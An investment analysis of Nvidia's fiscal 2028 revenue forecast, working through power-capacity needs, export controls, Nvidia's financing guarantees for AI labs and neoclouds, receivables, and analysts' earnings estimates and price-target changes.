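Huang answered that many of these chips do only inference, which means running finished models, and serve a single cloud or service. Nvidia's systems handle every stage, from preparing data and training a model to running AI agents, and customers can use them in any cloud. He expects AI companies to need computing all over the world, often in data centers that others have built and where Nvidia's hardware is already installed. He told another analyst that a customer spending $60 billion on a gigawatt wants equipment it can reassign when its models or workloads change.

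His point about flexibility is right, and rental prices support it. Companies are renewing leases on Hopper GPUs at higher prices years after the chips came out, which they would be unlikely to do if the hardware had a narrow use. His point about a single cloud is getting weaker, however, because Google now sells its chips to other companies. They compete with Nvidia's for those customers as well as for space in Google's own data centers. Alphabet said that its free cash flow in the third quarter was lower partly because it was building inventory for sales of TPU systems.

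For fiscal 2028, one percentage point of a $1.3 trillion capex total is $13 billion, or about three points of revenue growth for Nvidia. If four percentage points of that spending shifted to custom chips and Nvidia found no other buyers, its growth would fall to about 63%. The shortage makes this unlikely next year, because Nvidia could sell the systems elsewhere and because makers of custom chips need the same scarce memory and packaging. The risk will be greater once supply catches up, which Kress doesn't expect before the end of fiscal 2028.

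Customers can also reduce their need for chips of any kind. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI agent, more than 10 times as cost-efficient over the next year. So far, cheaper AI has led to more use. Kress said in November that the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen almost 60% since May while GPU rental prices rose.

### How many gigawatts the forecast needs

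Kress's figures for revenue per gigawatt can be used to estimate how much power capacity the forecast implies. Customers would need about 17 gigawatts if all $689 billion of data center sales came from Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt, or about 28 gigawatts if all of it came from Blackwell, at $25 billion.

The mix of products in the quarterly path used earlier narrows this down:

| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
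|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin revenue | $52 billion | $456 billion |
| Power needed at $40 billion per gigawatt | 1.3 gigawatts | 11.4 gigawatts |
| Blackwell and other revenue | $341 billion | $247 billion |
| Power needed at $25 billion per gigawatt | 13.6 gigawatts | 9.9 gigawatts |
| Total | 15 gigawatts | 21 gigawatts |

Customers would therefore need about 21 gigawatts of power for the systems Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028, roughly twice New York City's peak demand. That is 40% more than this year, while revenue grows 75%. The move to Vera Rubin accounts for the difference.

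Each missing gigawatt of data center capacity would cost Nvidia $25 billion to $40 billion in sales, or six to nine percentage points of growth. A power shortage would reduce Blackwell sales first, because customers with a fixed supply of electricity will prefer the newer Vera Rubin. Kress said Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, and even a small part of that gain would be enough reason to choose it.

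The 21 gigawatts are an estimate of equipment sold. The need for new sites could be smaller, because some customers will remove old servers and reuse the building. Higher prices in fiscal 2028 would also raise revenue per gigawatt, if Kress's $40 billion doesn't already include them. But data centers need power for storage, ordinary servers and other companies' AI chips too, so the industry has to build more capacity than Nvidia's systems need.

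### Comparing the need with what customers are building

We can check both the method and the forecast against Kress's figures for neoclouds. She expected them to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier, so they are adding about 5. Nvidia's ACIE revenue of $173 billion in fiscal 2027 corresponds to 6.6 gigawatts at this year's product mix. Neoclouds would account for about three-quarters of that, with AI labs, governments and ordinary companies taking the rest. That split is reasonable, so the conversion seems roughly right.

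In fiscal 2028, half of the 21 gigawatts would go to ACIE customers. If neoclouds again took three-quarters of that half, they would have to add about 8 gigawatts in a year, as much as they expect to have in total at the end of 2026. They recently grew by a larger percentage, but from a much smaller base, and they need outside money for nearly every site.

Hyperscalers would need the other 10.5 gigawatts. At Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt, which is too high for Blackwell sites, that capacity would cost $630 billion. This is about half of the projected $1.3 trillion budget, so the budget is large enough if it materializes. If the budget were $1.1 trillion instead, those sites would take 57% of it, leaving less for custom chips, ordinary servers and buildings for later years.

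Large announced projects are weak evidence for fiscal 2028 revenue. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but they run through 2030. The 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site that Nvidia helped to secure doesn't open until fiscal 2029. Developers often announce a site's final size, which it may not reach for years, so the relevant figure for this forecast is the capacity that will have power by about December 2027.

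### Power, construction and local opposition

Microsoft's lowered capex guidance is the clearest sign so far that data center construction is running late. The cut was about 3% of its 2026 capex, and Microsoft still expects to spend more this quarter than last. But if 3% of Nvidia's data center sales were delayed past fiscal 2028, Nvidia would lose about $21 billion of that year's revenue, or five percentage points of growth, which would cancel the entire forecast increase it announced in November.

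Delivery delays reduce fiscal 2028 revenue only if they push sales past the end of the year. On the 18% growth path, Nvidia would sell about $18 billion a week in the last quarter. If customers took delivery an average of a week later than they had a year before, growth would fall by about four percentage points.

A data center may open late because the utility needs years to connect a large new user to the grid. Developers that generate their own power have to wait for gas turbines. Transformers, switchgear and electricians are also scarce. Nvidia has tried to shorten the work with standard designs, including a modular layout called DSX POD. These designs help with what goes inside the building but can't make a utility build a substation faster.

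Local opposition has grown along with the projects. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and some local governments have paused approvals. After the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections, 东方财富网 noted that regulation could hold back demand for computing. Kress replied that demand from AI agents would continue through 2027 and into 2028. That may well be true, but permit delays could still hold customers back.

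Most of this opposition will probably affect later years more than fiscal 2028. Customers often secure sites two or three years ahead, so a project that a county rejects today would typically have opened in late 2028 or 2029. Customers already have the land for the sites that count for this forecast, and most of those sites have permits. A court, a refused grid connection or a state rule that makes large users wait for power could still stop them, and a change in electricity tariffs could make some less profitable.

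Nvidia can also reduce the effect of delays by sending systems to customers who are ready for them, which is how Kress says it allocates supply. This works well when a few sites are late and others are waiting, but it wouldn't work if a lack of power delayed many customers in the same months. Nvidia will also have far more systems to place in the second half of fiscal 2028. Installation seems to be a smaller problem, since Kerravala reported that hyperscalers got started quickly.

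### China and the new export controls

Nvidia's fourth-quarter guidance assumes no data center compute revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). "Compute" means AI chips and the systems built around them, so this assumption doesn't cover networking equipment or PC chips.

The August forecast for fiscal 2028 left out the same sales to China, and the November forecast almost certainly does too. Kress attributed the increase to demand and supply, and did not suggest that Nvidia had started including China.

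If licenses allowed more sales to China, they would add revenue, but probably not much. In the second quarter, Nvidia shipped H200 chips, part of the older Hopper generation, to customers based in China under US government licenses. These sales made up less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $890 million. A full year of sales at that rate would add less than one percentage point to fiscal 2028 growth, and the margin would be lower than on Nvidia's other sales.

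Draft US export controls proposed this autumn would limit Chinese cloud providers' access to advanced chips at data centers outside China, EconoTimes reported in November, naming Alibaba among the companies affected. Existing controls have focused on what American companies can ship to China, so Chinese companies can still use the chips in other countries. The new rules would probably affect Southeast Asia most, because Chinese cloud companies already have many data centers there.

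Sales of this kind are harder to exclude from a forecast because a neocloud in Malaysia that buys Nvidia systems is a Malaysian customer in Nvidia's accounts, even if it rents them to a Chinese company. Nvidia's business with national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July. Stricter rules could slow licenses or add paperwork for some of these buyers. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its revenue depends on Chinese users abroad. Each 1% of data center sales would be about $7 billion in fiscal 2028, or 1.6 percentage points of growth.

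U.S. lawmakers want Huang to answer questions about Chinese access to advanced chips, according to EconoTimes. On the day it reported its November results, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

Kress said on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply despite the new controls. As long as that remains true, Nvidia can sell a system to another customer if the controls block the original sale, so they should have little effect on fiscal 2028 revenue. The replacement buyer would still need a finished site and the money, and many buyers outside the hyperscalers can get that money only with Nvidia's help.

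## How to check how much demand depends on Nvidia's own credit

Some of Nvidia's customers need its help to raise money. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said AI labs for which the company expects to use its own balance sheet would contribute "roughly a quarter of our business next year". A quarter of $741 billion is about $185 billion. Without that revenue, Nvidia would grow 31% in fiscal 2028 instead of 75%.

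### What the quarter includes

The $185 billion covers everything those labs are expected to use, including computing they could pay for without help. Kress said, for example, that Nvidia would support nearly 2 gigawatts for an unnamed lab that had already secured a lot of Nvidia capacity on its own. The amount that depends on Nvidia's credit is therefore less than $185 billion, but Nvidia hasn't said how much less.

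In other ways the figure may be too low. Kress said the rest of Nvidia's computing would go to customers that are investment grade (considered safe borrowers by rating agencies) or backed by an investment-grade company. That describes who uses the systems, but the buyer may still be a neocloud with weak credit, even if it rents everything to Microsoft. Nvidia is itself investment grade, so her wording could also cover neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's promises.

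The labs' share also has to rise quickly. Kress estimated in November that the major frontier labs would provide about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is about $59 billion for fiscal 2027. The two groups of labs may differ, but if they largely overlap, their purchases would triple, and the increase would supply about 40% of the $318 billion that Nvidia has to add.

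### How each form of support works

Equity investment is the simplest way for Nvidia to finance demand for its own systems. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends $7 billion of it on computing. Much of that goes to cloud companies, which use part of it to buy Nvidia systems. Nvidia records those sales as revenue but records the shares as an asset, so the $10 billion isn't counted as a cost of those sales. If the lab later fails, Nvidia reports the loss on a separate line and doesn't reduce the earlier year's revenue.

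Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. Even if all of it came back as purchases in a single year, it would be less than 7% of forecast revenue. But lenders are more willing to finance a company with a lot of equity, so $50 billion in shares can support much more borrowing than that. As of July, Nvidia had promised another $25 billion of equity investments, according to its second-quarter commentary, and only $3 billion of that was due in fiscal 2028.

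A lease guarantee works differently because Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults. Suppose a neocloud rents a data center for 15 years at $1 billion a year, and Nvidia guarantees the rent because the developer's bank doubts that the neocloud will last. If the neocloud defaults after six years, $9 billion of rent remains. A new tenant paying $700 million a year for the remaining nine years would reduce Nvidia's loss to $2.7 billion.

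These guarantees cover only the land, power and building shell, so the tenant still has to find the money for the computers. Nvidia has also signed leases itself, worth $20 billion over about 15 years, and expects to pass them on to other companies. If no one takes them, Nvidia has to pay the rent.

In a revenue-sharing agreement, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Lenders normally want to see a long contract with one strong tenant, but a neocloud may prefer to rent to many smaller customers. Nvidia's promise gives the lender a minimum income to count on. Suppose the minimum is $400 million a year:

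| Rent from the neocloud's customers | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives, with a 10% share above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $150 million | nothing |
| $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| $1 billion | nothing | $60 million |

Nvidia also sells the neocloud its hardware, so Kress said it gets "paid twice". But in a bad year, Nvidia would pay rent on chips it had already sold. Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds totaled $36 billion in July, of which $6 billion falls in fiscal 2028.

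Longer payment terms are an ordinary form of credit. If Nvidia delivers $10 billion of systems in July and the customer has 90 days to pay instead of 45, Nvidia still records the revenue in July but waits until October for the cash. The customer gets an extra month and a half to borrow the money or start earning rent on the systems.

The largest figure is the $500 billion of outside capital that Nvidia plans to help raise with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. These firms would set up financing platforms for the labs' data centers with money from long-term investors such as insurers and pension funds. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for about 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia would receive about $333 billion of that money.

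To support $185 billion of Nvidia sales at the same ratio, the labs or their landlords would need about $278 billion in total. The planned platforms alone could cover that if they raised more than half of their target in time, but the August announcement was about money still to be raised. The label "third-party capital" also does not specify who takes the first loss if a lab stops paying. If Nvidia does, the platform would be much closer to a guarantee.

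### The Ohio site

Nvidia's biggest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike campus in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer linked to the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building data centers there for OpenAI, which will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the buildings will contain only Nvidia infrastructure.

Nvidia signed the guarantees in August 2026 and capped them at $105 billion. They take effect in phases as conditions are met, including that the data centers are ready for service. Nvidia expects the first obligations in fiscal 2029, and its exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

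In return for that risk, Nvidia gets a customer for several generations of hardware. It estimates that each generation at the site could consist of about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, which is 1.4 to 1.9 times the guarantee cap. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate per gigawatt, doing so would raise its maximum exposure by about $94 billion.

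In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible guarantee more than twice the final size. Kress reportedly cut it to $105 billion and resisted some of Huang's other deals, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If that is right, she had already restrained Nvidia's dealmaking somewhat as finance chief, before she became interim chief executive.

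The Ohio site has little to do with fiscal 2028, though its $105 billion guarantee sounds alarming next to a single year's forecast. Nvidia might ship some racks in January 2028 for buildings that open soon afterward, but most of the site's revenue, and all of Nvidia's risk under the guarantee, comes later.

### The October figures

Nvidia's guarantees rose to $118 billion in October from $108.5 billion three months earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). As of October 25, Nvidia had made no payments under them.

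| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantees, signed in August | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| Other guarantees | $3.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Total guarantees | $108.5 billion | $118 billion |
| Cloud and lease commitments | $74 billion | $102 billion |

The total rose by only 9%, but guarantees outside Ohio nearly quadrupled. The guarantees outside Ohio matter more for fiscal 2028 because some of the buildings may open in time to receive Vera Rubin systems that year.

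Nvidia hasn't had to pay on any of its guarantees so far, which is good news but weak evidence that it rarely will. Nearly 90% of the guaranteed total is for a site where Nvidia can't owe anything before fiscal 2029, and the other guarantees are mostly new. It will take several years, including at least one bad year for AI, to learn how often Nvidia has to pay.

Only part of the $102 billion is support for customers. The July total of $74 billion consisted of $29 billion for cloud services that Nvidia uses in its own research, $25 billion for data centers it will use itself, and the $20 billion of leases it expects to pass on. The spending on cloud services is still slightly circular, because Nvidia rents computing from companies that buy its chips. But Nvidia has a large research staff and would need most of that computing anyway.

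The total in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* needs the same care. Nvidia's guarantees, agreements and onward leases for AI clouds came to about $60 billion in July, so the $170 billion presumably includes the Ohio site, where the tenant is a lab rather than an AI cloud.

### The conditions Kress described in November

Kress said in November that Nvidia's commitments to a neocloud begin only after the neocloud has secured its own financing and its capacity is running and has passed the contract's acceptance tests. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing.

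Technopolis News reported that similar conditions apply to the OpenAI guarantee and described them as previously unpublished. But Nvidia had already disclosed in August that the Ohio guarantees would start only as data centers became ready for service. The new information is mainly about the neoclouds, and Kress called it a clarification of existing terms.

The conditions protect Nvidia from paying for half-built data centers. They also make its reported revenue more trustworthy, because a neocloud has to buy its racks before it can run them. When Nvidia records the sale, its own promise hasn't taken effect yet, so the money has to come from someone else.

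They may also slow some sales. Suppose a neocloud needs $6 billion for a 100-megawatt site. Nvidia will support the site's income once it works, but the lender alone bears the risk that a transformer arrives a year late. The lender will probably ask for a higher interest rate or more of the neocloud's own money. Weaker neoclouds may have to wait until they can meet those terms.

For fiscal 2028, the protection is worth more to Nvidia than the sales it loses as a result. Nvidia already gives scarce systems to customers whose sites and funding are ready, so a neocloud that can't get a loan will usually lose its place to another buyer. That would change if supply caught up with demand. The conditions also don't protect Nvidia against a customer that opens on time and fails three years later, which is the larger risk in a 15-year lease.

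Kress said Nvidia would continue to help with financing but was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to support. If she becomes much more selective, that could reduce sales more than the conditions do.

### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, noted after the August results that hyperscale revenue had grown 13% in a quarter, while revenue from all other customers had grown 25%. He argued that Nvidia was funding the buyers behind that faster growth through longer payment terms, $101 billion of equity in startups and neoclouds, and what he estimated to be $581 billion of commitments, guarantees and leases. The Information compared Nvidia to a central bank that backstops both its customers and their demand.

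The strongest form of the objection is that Nvidia's revenue no longer measures what customers can afford. A lab that can't borrow on its own gets money from Nvidia, or a loan backed by Nvidia, and spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the sale at once, but the risk remains for up to 20 years. Strong sales then raise the value of Nvidia's shares and of its stakes in the labs, which makes the next round of financing easier. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on its equity holdings.

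Nvidia's willingness to help a customer is also poor evidence that the customer is financially sound. Nvidia earns $29 billion of gross profit on $40 billion of systems at a 72.5% margin. It could lose $10 billion on a guarantee that made the sale possible and still have $19 billion of that profit left, while a bank that earned only interest would turn down the same deal.

If demand for AI fell, customers would default just as Nvidia's sales and the value of its shareholdings were falling. This happened to telephone equipment makers such as Lucent, which lent money to new phone companies in the late 1990s and lost both the loans and the customers when those companies failed.

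Kress said in August that Nvidia knew "some will call this circular financing". She argued that the labs have real and fast-growing demand, and are short of credit because they are young. She also said that under the revenue-sharing agreements, independent lenders still judge every deal on its merits and Nvidia isn't making loans. If a customer fails, other customers can use the hardware.

Some of the criticism is weaker than it looks. About half of Tunguz's $581 billion is money Nvidia owes its suppliers for parts, which doesn't finance any customer. Nvidia says it gave the longer payment terms to investment-grade customers rather than financially weak ones. The growth gap Tunguz pointed to reversed in the next quarter, when hyperscale revenue grew faster than ACIE revenue.

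Nvidia's point about independent lenders is only partly right. Kress said the minimum revenue guarantee gives lenders the confidence to finance a project, so they are judging the neocloud and Nvidia together. Their judgment is more independent when Nvidia guarantees only the building, because whoever finances the computers still has to trust the tenant to repay.

If one customer with a few thousand newer GPUs failed, other users would quickly rent them, since companies are renewing even old Hopper rentals at higher prices. A large lab's hardware would be much harder to place. The Ohio site alone will have more than half as much capacity as all neoclouds together were expected to have at the end of 2026. If OpenAI left, that capacity would come onto the market at once and push down rents everywhere, including at other sites Nvidia supports. Even if the racks could go elsewhere, Nvidia would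 still be responsible for the rent in Ohio.

### What borrowing costs and funding show

Neoclouds borrow at high rates. In May 2025 CoreWeave, the best-known of them, paid 9.25% on a $2 billion bond. That is an old figure for such a fast-moving business, but it is useful for testing how much Nvidia's credit is worth. Here is a rough yearly budget for a neocloud that builds 1 gigawatt for $60 billion and borrows 80% of the money:

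| Cost | At 9.25% interest | At 6% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia systems, $40 billion over five years | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Building and power equipment, $20 billion over 20 years | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Interest on $48 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Electricity and staff (assumed) | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $14.4 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Rent needed per GPU-hour | $5.17 | $4.63 |

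The last row assumes about 353,000 GPUs, at the density Nvidia expects in Ohio, rented out 90% of the time. The 6% rate is an assumption about what a borrower with Nvidia's support might pay.

In this example, better credit lowers the rent a neocloud needs to break even by about 10%. Market rents can easily change by more than that. The 60% rise in B300 rents is worth far more to a neocloud than cheaper debt. If rents fell 20% below the break-even level in the first column, even the neocloud that borrowed at 6% would lose money. Falling rents would therefore be an earlier and more serious warning than rising interest rates.

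High rents haven't been enough to satisfy investors. *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that Firmus, an Australian neocloud, had failed to sell shares to the public and that Nvidia was in talks to back it. A company that turns to its supplier for money just after investors reject it is exactly the case critics have in mind, even if Huang may well be right about neocloud demand. If more neoclouds do the same, Nvidia will have to choose between backing less creditworthy customers and losing some orders.

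The labs have had no trouble raising money so far. Kress said AI companies worldwide raised more than $400 billion in venture funding in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. She said they spend roughly 70% of it on computing, which would be about $280 billion of the first-half money. Some of the funding came from Nvidia, but the nearly $50 billion it has invested in frontier labs, over a longer period, is at most an eighth of the $400 billion.

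Labs that rent their computing also don't have to pay $185 billion in one year. That much Vera Rubin hardware would fill about 4.6 gigawatts, and at the break-even rent in the first column, the labs would pay about $67 billion a year for it. Their recent fundraising could cover one year. But a lender wants to be sure of the rent for at least five years, and a landlord for 15 or 20. No lab can promise that from venture money, so Nvidia's credit backs the rent in later years, even for a lab with plenty of cash today.

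Whether the labs can keep paying depends on their revenue. Kress said nearly 20 AI startups had reached annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. But at the same break-even rent, $1 billion a year pays for only about 70 megawatts. OpenAI would need around $61 billion a year to rent the whole Ohio site fully equipped, and few companies could replace it as a tenant.

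Huang said in August that two of the labs in which Nvidia had invested would probably go public soon. Their listing documents should be the best available check on how much demand depends on Nvidia's credit, because they have to include audited revenue, losses and future payments for computing. A successful listing would also reduce a lab's need for that credit, while a lab whose listing failed would probably ask Nvidia for more.

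### Customer concentration and unpaid bills

Four direct customers each account for 11% to 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and together they account for just under half. A direct customer is a company that buys from Nvidia itself, often an assembler or distributor. An assembler that accounts for 13% of Nvidia's revenue may be building racks for several cloud companies, and one hyperscaler may buy through several assemblers.

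These percentages show who owes Nvidia money. If one assembler with 12% of sales stopped paying, Nvidia could immediately lose several billion dollars, regardless of the credit of the assembler's own customers. The percentages don't measure how much Nvidia depends on OpenAI or any other lab, because a lab can rent from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave at the same time without appearing on Nvidia's customer list.

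Days sales outstanding (DSO) measures how long customers take to pay Nvidia. It divides unpaid customer bills by revenue for the quarter and multiplies the result by the number of days in the quarter. DSO rose from 45 days in April to 60 in July, when customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion. If DSO had stayed at 45 days, they would have owed about $48 billion, so the increase represents roughly $15 billion of extra credit.

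Nvidia said it had given some investment-grade customers longer payment terms on large purchases that would ship over several quarters. That is plausible, since a hyperscaler placing a very large order can ask for better terms, but it still means that revenue grew faster than cash. Operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion in the first quarter to $24.1 billion in the second, partly because of cash taxes.

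The October DSO is accounts receivable from the balance sheet divided by $115.8 billion and multiplied by 91. If DSO had stayed at 60 days, customers would have owed about $76 billion on October 25. A larger balance would mean that Nvidia was again waiting longer to be paid, and one near $57 billion would mean that DSO had returned to 45 days. The current quarter has 14 weeks, so its multiplier is 98, and using 91 would make collection look about four days faster than it was.

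A high DSO would be more worrying if the late payers were neoclouds. The notes in the delayed Form 10-Q should list large customers' shares of receivables as well as revenue. A customer whose share of receivables is much larger than its share of revenue is either taking longer to pay or received a big delivery late in the quarter.

### How much of the growth is at risk

Nvidia can easily afford the support it has promised for fiscal 2028. Even if every guarantee outside Ohio came due in full and it also had to pay all $6 billion scheduled that year under its AI cloud agreements, the cost would be $19 billion. In the October quarter alone, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to its results release.

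The greater danger to the forecast is that the labs can't get enough financing, with or without Nvidia, and buy less. The effect would depend on how many of their systems Nvidia could sell to others:

| Share of the labs' $185 billion that falls through | Growth if nobody else buys the systems | Growth if others buy half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| A quarter | 64% | 70% |
| Half | 53% | 64% |
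| All | 31% | 53% |

In a shortage, other buyers should take many of the systems. If customers' plans would double Nvidia's revenue, as Kress said in August, demand for fiscal 2028 exceeds the forecast by about $106 billion. In theory, that excess would replace more than half of the labs' purchases.

However, some of the unmet demand comes from the labs themselves or from clouds that plan to rent to them, and it would disappear along with the orders it was supposed to replace. A problem at one lab would probably lower Nvidia's growth by only a few points. If lenders lost confidence in AI labs as a group, growth could fall to between 50% and 65%. Nvidia's guarantees would do little to prevent this, because lenders would start to worry about how many promises Nvidia had made.

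## How analysts changed their estimates

Analysts at banks and brokerages turn these risks into one estimate of Nvidia's profit, usually expressed as earnings per share (EPS), which is net income divided by the number of shares. They use EPS to set a price target, their opinion of what a share should be worth in about a year. In November, UBS and Jefferies cut their targets the day after Nvidia raised its revenue forecast. The arithmetic shows how a higher revenue forecast can be consistent with lower price targets.

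### From revenue to earnings per share

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Nvidia's forecast | $741 billion |
| Gross profit | $741 billion × 72.5% | $537 billion |
| Operating costs | Assumption | $50 billion |
| Profit before tax | $537 billion − $50 billion | $487 billion |
| Net income | $487 billion × 83%, after 17% tax | $404 billion |
| EPS | $404 billion ÷ 24.2 billion shares | $16.70 |

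The 72.5% is the midpoint of Nvidia's margin forecast. The share count comes from dividing third-quarter net income of $65.3 billion (CBS News, *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*, 2026) by earnings of $2.70 a share (The Bull, *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle*, 2026). The tax rate is the midpoint of the 16% to 18% that Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027 (Kyal, *Nvidia postQ*, 2026).

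Operating costs are mostly research and salaries. In August, Nvidia forecast operating costs of about $9 billion for the third quarter, a rate of about $36 billion a year. The example uses $50 billion because the company is growing fast and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, for $12.9 billion. It excludes interest income and any gains or losses on Nvidia's investments.

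One percentage point of gross margin is worth about 25 cents a share:

$741 billion × 1% × 83% ÷ 24.2 billion = $0.25

The other inputs matter too:

| Change | Effect on EPS |
|---|---|
| One point of gross margin | 25 cents |
| One point of tax | 20 cents |
| $5 billion of operating costs | 17 cents |
| 1% fewer shares | 17 cents |
| One point of revenue growth | 11 cents |

The five points of growth that Kress added in November are worth about 53 cents a share. A gross margin two points below the forecast would cancel almost all of that gain, so an analyst who fully accepts the revenue forecast can still have a low earnings estimate.

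JPMorgan raised its fiscal 2028 earnings estimate to $17.20 per share after the results, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜小摩：升英伟达目标价至230美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's note. That is 3% more than in the example, but it doesn't require more revenue than Nvidia expects, because either operating costs of $36 billion or 3% fewer shares would produce the same result. Nvidia has added $150 billion to its share buyback program, enough to retire about 4% of its shares at $156 each.

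The bank expects earnings of $9.66 a share for fiscal 2027, so its estimates imply that earnings will grow 78%, slightly faster than revenue. That is possible even with a lower gross margin, because operating costs don't have to rise in proportion to sales.

### Estimates before and after the August forecast

Before August 26, analysts expected 44% growth, according to Visible Alpha's consensus, and $570 billion of revenue, according to FactSet's. Morningstar forecast roughly the same revenue in its own model. Nvidia's forecast of close to $700 billion was 23% higher than FactSet's consensus.

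The analysts had forecast the quarter that was ending much more accurately. Kyal reported that second-quarter revenue was 4.2% above Visible Alpha's consensus and adjusted EPS 6% above it. The analysts' estimates for each customer group were less accurate. Hyperscale revenue was 11.7% higher than they expected, while ACIE revenue was 4.1% lower. They had expected too much from customers outside the hyperscalers that quarter, which weakens Huang's argument that most people overlook those customers, at least as far as analysts are concerned.

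Applying the example's method to each revenue figure gives an idea of how the forecasts affected earnings estimates. The first row is based on the assumption that analysts had expected the gross margin to stay at 75%.

| Fiscal 2028 revenue | Gross margin | EPS |
|---|---|---|
| $570 billion (FactSet consensus before August 26) | 75% | $12.95 |
| $700 billion (70% growth forecast) | 72.5% | $15.70 |
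| $741 billion (75% growth forecast) | 72.5% | $16.70 |

The August forecast was worth about $2.75 a share, or 21%. It would have been worth 60 cents more if Nvidia hadn't lowered its margin forecast the same day. The November increase was worth another dollar, counting both the larger fiscal 2027 base and the five extra points of growth.

Morningstar raised its fair value estimate, which is similar to a price target, by 11% after the August forecast, from $280 to $310. That is about half the rise in earnings in the example. A share's value depends on profits in all future years, so it rises by a smaller percentage than fiscal 2028 earnings if the analyst doesn't raise profit forecasts for later years as much.

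### The November consensus followed Nvidia

By mid-November, analysts' estimates had risen to match the August forecast but not exceed it. JPMorgan calculated that $741 billion was 6% above market expectations, which implies a consensus of about $699 billion just before the results. 金融界 does not name the data firm. By the example's method, revenue of $699 billion would produce EPS of about $15.70.

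The average estimate of $699 billion equals the $411 billion that the market then expected for fiscal 2027, increased by the 70% growth rate that Nvidia gave. Individual estimates may have varied widely, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most analysts probably applied Nvidia's growth rate to their fiscal 2027 estimates.

The consensus was a useful independent check before August, when it was $130 billion lower than Nvidia's forecast. It has since lost most of its usefulness. If analysts do the same again, the consensus will rise to about $741 billion, which will be weak evidence that the forecast is right. A December consensus still close to $700 billion would be more informative, because it would mean that analysts had seen the new forecast and chosen not to adopt it.

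For the fourth quarter, The Bull cited an LSEG revenue consensus of $125.1 billion, while JPMorgan compared Nvidia's guidance with $124 billion. The midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, $130 billion, was 4% to 5% above these figures. Third-quarter adjusted earnings per share were $2.68, compared with the $2.48 analysts had expected.

### Changes at individual firms

| Date (2026) | Firm | Old target | New target | Reason or new estimate |
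|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results | Mizuho | $250 | $220 | Leadership |
| November 16 | UBS | $300 | $240 | – |
| November 18 | UBS | $240 | $220 | Concern about growth in 2028 |
| November 18 | Jefferies | $300 | $250 | – |
| By November 19 | Evercore ISI | – | $184 | – |
| November 19 | JPMorgan | $215 | $230 | EPS raised to $9.66 for fiscal 2027 and $17.20 for fiscal 2028 |
| December 7 | UBS | $220 | $170 | – |

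UBS made three of the cuts. It had raised its target from $280 after the August forecast, and the target was $300 by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferies Cuts Nvidia Target to $250, $10 Above UBS' Figure* (2026). The first cut, to $240, came the day before the results, according to 金融界's *瑞银：将英伟达目标价下调至240美元* (2026), so it can't have been a response to the new forecast. The second, to $220, came the day after the results, according to 金融界's *瑞银：将英伟达目标价下调至220美元* (2026). UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri kept his buy rating, according to *UBS stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Buy'* (2026).

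Lyall (2026), in *Nvidia faces 2028 growth concerns as UBS cuts price target to US$220*, linked the second cut to concerns about growth in 2028, which could mean the fiscal or the calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 is almost the same as calendar 2027, so calendar 2028 would be the year after the one Nvidia has forecast. The calendar-year reading better explains why UBS cut its target one day after Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 revenue forecast, but Arcuri may also doubt that Nvidia will reach 75%.

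UBS made its third cut two weeks after Huang's return, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银将英伟达目标价从220美元下调至170美元* (2026), so his absence can't explain the cut. Several Wall Street analysts had welcomed his reinstatement in notes published by November 24, according to *Reaktion der Wall Street auf Nvidia* (2026).

JPMorgan is the only firm in the table that raised its target, and it started from a much lower level than UBS or Jefferies. It called the near-term outlook strong and the product roadmap on schedule, but said that questions about leadership, regulation and financing remained and that the shares might stay volatile. The Evercore ISI figure comes from 中金在线's *瑞银：将英伟达目标价下调至220美元* (2026). The size of that cut is unknown without the old target.

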